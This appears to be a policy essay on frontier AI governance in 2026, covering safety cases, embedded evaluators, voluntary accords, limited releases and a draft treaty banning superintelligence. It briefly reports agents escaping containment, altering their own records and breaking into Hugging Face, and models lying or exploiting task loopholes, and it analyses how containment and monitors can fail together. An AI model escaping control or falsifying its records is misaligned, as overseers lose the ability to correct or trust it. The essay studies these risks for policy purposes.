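*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Developers of other safety-critical systems have long written safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

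OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level of capability and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Six weeks later, OpenAI said that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Because the company had only just described this as an aspiration, at least some of these cases are probably much less thorough than an aviation engineer would expect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, added that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before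 release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. By December, OpenAI had therefore adopted a version of its own proposal, but no outside body had to approve a safety case.

A safety case for training cannot rest mainly on tests of the finished model. OpenAI says it relies more on containment and monitoring at this stage, because it is less sure that the model does what its developers intend. The strength of a safety case based on these protections depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose agents escape containment in 1 run in 100, and monitors miss 1 escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in 1 run in 10,000. But if a fifth of the agents able to escape can also hide from the monitors, it happens in 1 run in 500, 20 times as often.

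The second assumption is more realistic, since the July agents both escaped and altered their own records. A reviewer should therefore ask for a joint test of containment and monitoring against the same agents. OpenAI's exercise before it resumed training was partly such a test.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the promise as employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo hoped to do such work itself, and it had good grounds for wanting this access. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testers who see only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging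 Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms.

| Organisation | What it examines | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI decides which staff they can approach freely |
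| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Advice mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many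 cases approves the members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the article's criticism.

These evaluators will see much more than someone who tests a finished model, but it is hard to call their access employee-like when an employee can read internal messages and ask any colleague a question. A more serious omission, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The Illinois audits are meant to do that from 2028.

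Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

The investigation of the July incident shows why the terms matter. Wijk and colleagues had six days on the premises, and OpenAI chose the period they could examine. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or the earlier incidents during training. They took no payment, but they say that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that their wish not to discourage future cooperation affected how they drafted the report. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A public body with a legal right to investigate would not have to worry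 about being invited back.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

By December the clearest result was at OpenAI. ITPro quotes the company as saying that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. An assessment of one training run is a start, but it covers less than an audit of the whole company would. In October an official was still suggesting ideas about whom the auditors should report to.

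In September, OpenAI itself urged Congress to pass stricter, binding rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting before the session ended in December, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports. Binding rules would also protect a careful company from rivals that sign the accord and then do little.

### Limited release as an exploratory activity

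A developer can release a model to a few customers, or release it widely with some functions restricted. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra. It first released the model to selected organisations, on 3 September, and the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions. Like a seabed mining test, a limited release lets a developer learn from a small amount of the activity before deciding whether to allow more.

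Limited use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to some of its staff. The model took unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole session and replayed some of the earlier cases. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that the ones they missed were of low severity. It then restored limited access. Renewed use was still a better test of the safeguards than the replay, which used a small set of cases of the kind they were built to catch.

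A limited release provides little evidence about misuse, though, because the developer chooses a small number of customers it trusts. Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public would try to use a model for a serious attack. Even if the 500 people with early access were no more trustworthy than the public, the expected number of attackers among them would be 0.05. The developer would almost certainly see no attacks, whether or not its safeguards worked. To test the safeguards, it would have to pay skilled people to attack them.

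The scale of a limited release depends on how many customers the developer admits, what the model refuses to do and how closely the developer monitors its use. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can also withdraw it. These limits last only while the developer chooses to keep them. OpenAI can widen access to Astra without inviting comments from anyone else, unlike a government that plans exploratory fishing in the Arctic, although the US government has shown that it can slow a release.

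At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and the board committee oversees the decision. These checks have had some effect, since OpenAI was still holding back the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in November. But the leaders are also responsible for revenue, and The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a company will find it easier to justify expansion if it decides what counts as success after seeing the results.

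A developer could prevent this by publishing a short plan before a limited release. The plan would state how many customers will get access and for how long, what the developer wants to learn, and which results would lead it to expand, continue or withdraw the release. An outside evaluator could then compare the results with the plan before the developer admits more customers.

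## Proposals to prohibit more advanced AI before it exists

Even a limited release comes after a developer has trained the model. Some researchers, politicians and AI company employees want governments to be able to stop development before that point. Their main worry is *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds humans at all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, so a ban would resemble the Arctic fisheries treaty, which keeps fleets out of waters they have never fished.

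### What the proposals would restrict

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, given in full in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Campaigners had called for a temporary pause in 2023, but one signatory emphasises in Asia Times that this statement does not.

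A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a possible treaty for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft has 15 articles and would put the United States and China in charge.

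On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, published a much milder letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026). In September, a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) went further and called on the leading developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately.

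| Proposal | What it would restrict | Threshold | Condition for lifting | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | None given | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Not specified |
| MIRI draft treaty | Large training runs and some AI research | 10²⁴ training operations | Still open; perhaps a record, over years, of solving safety problems | The United States and China, by consensus |
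| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | None given | Not applicable | Not specified |
| Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework | The pace of the leading developers | For them to negotiate | Safety research has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability | The developers, with outside verification |

None of the four has an end date. The MIRI draft is explicitly of unlimited duration.

The statement's conditions are hard to apply, even though they are easy to support. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. A consensus on safety would therefore require many of them to change their minds. The statement also doesn't specify whether 70% or 95% agreement would be enough.

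The "public buy-in" condition for lifting a ban has the same problem. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cited a poll in which 64% of people opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. These figures suggest that the public would back a ban today, but they don't show how much support would be enough to lift it, or whether people in one country could decide for the rest.

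*Pacing the Frontier* attracted senior signatories partly because it left such matters open. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and lists Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among the 1,224 signatories. Both companies endorsed the letter. By one count based on LinkedIn headcounts, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

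Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the letter played down the danger. He said that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once. thezvi thought this criticism was partly unfair, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. The letter is evidence that many people inside the companies want a way to slow down, but it sets no trigger for doing so, and its signatories may disagree completely about when to slow down.

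### Why the draft treaty limits computing power

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system against that definition, and no existing method reliably predicts what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. The draft therefore uses computing power as a proxy:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal.
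- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Developers may not use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

The upper limit is a tenth of the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it. The draft would therefore forbid training runs of a size that is now routine, although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they expect better methods to make each operation more productive, and because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

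Computing power alone does not determine what a model can do, so the draft also bans research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to train models outside monitored buildings. It permits research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis. A technical body under American and Chinese control would decide borderline cases and could allow exceptions.

### How to look for hidden development

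The United States and China would each suspect the other of cheating. The draft addresses this by requiring every country to register and consolidate its AI chips within 120 days. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

The next table shows how quickly a hidden group of chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. The times and the last column come from Scher and colleagues. The power figures are the number of chips multiplied by 700 watts per chip, excluding cooling.

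| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Power for the chips | Can satellites help find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 70 megawatts | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 7 megawatts | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 0.7 megawatts | Somewhat |
| 100 | 117 days | 0.07 megawatts | No |
| 16 | 2 years | 0.01 megawatts | No |

The middle rows are the most worrying because a cheat needs only 1,000 chips to break the limit in less than two weeks, and satellites may miss a site of that size. Inspectors would need several other kinds of evidence.

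*Chip inventories.* Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could add up production and sales records and compare the total with what countries declare:

missing chips = chips made − chips declared − chips certifiably destroyed

This works well for new chips but less well for those already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for 100 hidden groups of 1,000 chips. An inventory also does not show what anyone is doing with the chips.

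Satellites can see the transmission lines that a very large data centre needs, but aluminium smelters and desalination plants use similar amounts of power, so inspectors would have many legitimate sites to rule out. Suppose one of a country's 1,000 large electricity users hides a data centre, and a screening method detects 90% of hidden centres but also flags 5% of legitimate sites. It would flag about 51 sites, of which at most one would hide a data centre. The draft allows only 20 challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites at short notice) per country each year, so checking all 51 would take two and a half years unless the country's own authorities helped.

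Before a medium-sized training run, a developer would declare it by handing over the code, the data and an estimate of the operations needed. Inspectors could later rerun some of the work to check the declaration. They could also fit slow cables between the chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. These checks are strong for honest developers and declared sites, but they miss undeclared runs, including any that someone spreads over many unregistered groups of 16 chips.

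A country facing a challenge inspection would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. That would usually give it time to wipe a computer but not to remove a data centre unnoticed, since other countries could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The larger weakness is that the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first two members are the United States and China, so as drafted, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Negotiators should remove that veto, because they are also the countries most able to build superintelligence in secret.

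The draft promises whistleblowers anonymity, protection from retaliation and asylum. The value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret. If each person involved independently has a 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 78% for a project with 150 people and about 10% for one with ten. The real chances may be lower, because a government could choose loyal staff and threaten their families.

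Together, these methods would probably expose a secret project on the scale of today's largest data centres. They are much less likely to expose a small one, and technical progress makes small projects more capable.

### When fewer chips are enough

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after four years developers would need only about 1.2 × 10²² operations to reach a capability that takes 10²⁴ today. A few months later, the computing power required would fall below the level at which developers have to ask permission.

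The technical body could lower the limits, but it would then have to monitor smaller groups of chips. To cover the same capability, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, inspectors would have to track individual chips. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong.

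Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors could get little warning of the next such idea. Users also sometimes get better results from an old model by giving it better instructions, which requires no training.

This is why the draft bans research as well as large training runs. But research is the hardest activity for inspectors to observe. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing former AI researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in the riskiest organisations. That might be feasible for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, but it would not reliably find a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers. A ban based on computing power would therefore delay more advanced AI, and the length of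 the delay would depend on whether the research ban holds.

### Blinding lasers and South African uranium

Governments have banned weapons before armies widely adopted them. In 1995 they agreed on a protocol that forbids using or transferring laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but not developing or testing them. This limit was workable because a blinding laser in storage hurts nobody. It would be a poor model for superintelligence, which might cause harm while its developer was still training or testing it. Armies also gave up little because they had other weapons, whereas AI companies expect enormous profits.

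South Africa is a better precedent for checking what a country did in secret. It built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then had to check the country's declared stock of enriched uranium without having monitored its production. Inspectors used the enrichment plants' operating records to calculate how much the plants could have made. They found an apparent discrepancy at first, but after further work they concluded that the declaration was consistent with the records.

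Inspectors could similarly use old sales records and electricity bills to estimate how much computing a country had done. But copies of a model would be harder to account for than uranium, which has to be mined, because anyone can copy a model's weights in minutes and leave the original in place. South Africa had also decided to give up its weapons and opened its sites willingly. Inspectors would learn much less from a government that was still racing to build more advanced AI.

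### The argument for a conditional prohibition

The case for banning superintelligence until researchers can show it is safe goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence could cause harm that nobody can undo, including human extinction.
2. Nobody can safely find out by building it first and studying it afterwards.
3. The world can afford to wait.
4. Governments should therefore prohibit it until there is good evidence that it is safe.

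### Irreversible harm

Critics call the danger speculative. Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises their view that the case for a pause rests on "stacked premises that real machine learning systems have already disproven".

The first half of this objection has some merit. If a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is about 8%. If each has a 30% chance instead, it is about 0.2%. Disagreements about each step therefore produce a much larger disagreement about the overall chance, and nobody has observed how often any of these steps happens.

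Existing systems have not disproven the danger. None of them is superintelligent, so their good behaviour cannot show how a superintelligence would behave. As evidence of the danger, Scher and colleagues note that users can still trick models into breaking their developers' rules, and that models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern, although it was far less serious than extinction.

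Supporters of a prohibition argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. They are right that an unlikely danger can justify precautions. But the 10% figure is a judgement by experts who disagree widely, so supporters should present it as a reason to take the risk seriously, not as a measured rate.

### Evidence before or after

A seabed regulator can let a company mine one small strip and study the damage. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence say it can't be tested this way, because a system that escaped control might prevent anyone from correcting the mistake. Even a model that stays under control creates a lasting problem, because governments must then monitor everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping AI development well before it reaches dangerous capabilities, because nobody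 knows exactly where the danger begins.

Opponents reply that researchers learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems, and that a ban would therefore leave everyone less prepared for whatever comes next. Some researchers also hope to use more capable models to solve *alignment*, the problem of making AI reliably do what its developers intend, so that only a short pause would be needed.

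Scher and colleagues answer that researchers can continue to study existing models. They doubt that slightly stronger models could solve alignment quickly, and point out that such models might themselves be misaligned. Their doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Even if alignment methods work on today's models, the ban prevents researchers from finding out whether they work on stronger ones.

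The Arctic treaty has the same difficulty, since its parties cannot learn from exploratory fishing until they agree on rules for it. The MIRI draft lets the technical body authorise training runs above the limit for purposes such as safety evaluations, and negotiators could resolve the difficulty by developing this exception into an exploratory stage. They would need to specify how much larger each new model may be, how researchers will contain it and which results would stop the series. Small steps are still risky, but they are easier to justify than going without evidence indefinitely or jumping to the largest model a company can afford.

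### The cost of waiting

AI might speed up medical research, so under a prohibition people could die of diseases that a more advanced system would have helped cure. Those deaths would be irreversible too. The draft reduces them by allowing people to keep using existing models and to develop narrow ones for medicine and other fields, but it cannot eliminate them.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger:

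a halt is worthwhile if (reduction in the chance of catastrophe) × (harm from a catastrophe) > (yearly cost of delay) × (years)

If a catastrophe would be as bad as 1,000 years of delay, a 20-year halt would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points to be justified. People who count the loss of future generations would put the harm far higher and accept a smaller reduction. But someone could believe the chance of catastrophe is 10% and still oppose a halt if they expected researchers to make little progress on safety during it.

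Whether a halt is worthwhile depends partly on whether rivals join it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. As an invented example, suppose a 20-year halt lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points if everyone complies, but raises it by three if a secret project takes the lead. With a 50% chance of full compliance, the average reduction is one point, too little to make the halt worthwhile. With an 80% chance, it is 3.4 points, which is enough. Because the result depends so much on compliance, supporters cannot leave verification to be settled later.

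The draft encourages countries to join by letting only members buy AI chips from other members. It permits sanctions against countries that refuse to join or that cheat and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. That promise might not hold between nuclear powers, and a mistaken accusation could start a war. This is probably the proposal's most serious drawback, and the inequality above leaves it out.

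The remaining objection is that a temporary ban might never end. One OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* promised to fight any "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could veto the end of the ban. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips before leaving. The Arctic treaty is much easier to get out of, since a single objection can end it for everyone in 2037.

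Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long alignment will take, so the world should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if research goes well. This justifies leaving out an end date, but not leaving open the conditions for lifting the halt. Negotiators could agree at the start on which problems researchers must solve, what would count as a solution and who outside the two governments would check it. The draft already provides for a review conference every three years, which could report publicly on which conditions remain unmet.

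### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Companies could in principle stop without a treaty, and Anthropic once promised to do so. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set required safeguards for each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training" if its models outpaced its safety procedures.

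On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed this commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

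Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. The table lists invented values for one company, where higher numbers are better for that company.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains by continuing. The same is true for the rival, so both continue and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both paused. A promise to pause does not change these numbers, so each company has a reason to break it. To change them, a government would have to penalise companies that continue.

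But a company that truly fears catastrophe may value winning the race less. If continuing while its rival pauses is worth only 2, the company does best by matching its rival, so it should pause if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to pause. If five rivals must all pause and each decides independently, it would need to be about 87% sure of each one (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). With these payoffs, reliable verification could be enough without penalties, but doubt about a single competitor can undo the agreement.

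Anthropic's stated position fits the second version better. Its new policy includes commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such commitments are more stable than a promise to stop unilaterally, but they have no effect until someone can establish what the others are doing, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself.

Critics fairly complain that Anthropic gave up the pledge before competition had forced it to choose. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered this a broken commitment, and that some now trust no company's safety promises. Anthropic can also change the rules again whenever it likes, and its published version history shows three more revisions by the end of May.

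The temporary pauses of summer and autumn 2026 show that companies will sometimes pause unilaterally. Those pauses followed embarrassing incidents that required urgent repairs, and they lasted only days or weeks, so the companies lost little ground to rivals. A company that stopped for years while its rivals continued would lose far more. Voluntary pledges can still be useful as drafts of future rules. GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

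Developers who want to stop together also face a legal problem. Another OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* mentioned antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A government could solve this by authorising the agreement or imposing the limit itself.

### Bills and diplomacy by late 2026

Legislators have so far focused on the release of models. The proposed American AI Security Act would let officials delay a release, and a British parliamentary committee wants a regulator that could delay or ban one. Neither proposal would stop a company from training a more capable model and using it internally, which is what supporters of a ban on more advanced AI fear most.

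Diplomacy is at an even earlier stage. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The United States calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement did not commit either side to limiting training. Scher and colleagues had suggested preparing for a treaty with hotlines like this one, followed by confidential exchanges about data centres and advance notice of the largest training runs.

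The two governments could begin those exchanges without agreeing whether to ban anything. The most urgent task is to record where AI chips are now. Most countries that want a moratorium on seabed mining have not said exactly what evidence would end it, and AI negotiators may likewise spend years arguing over conditions. Meanwhile, companies will resell chips and discard old sales records, and each year it will be harder to establish how many chips existed when the talks began.
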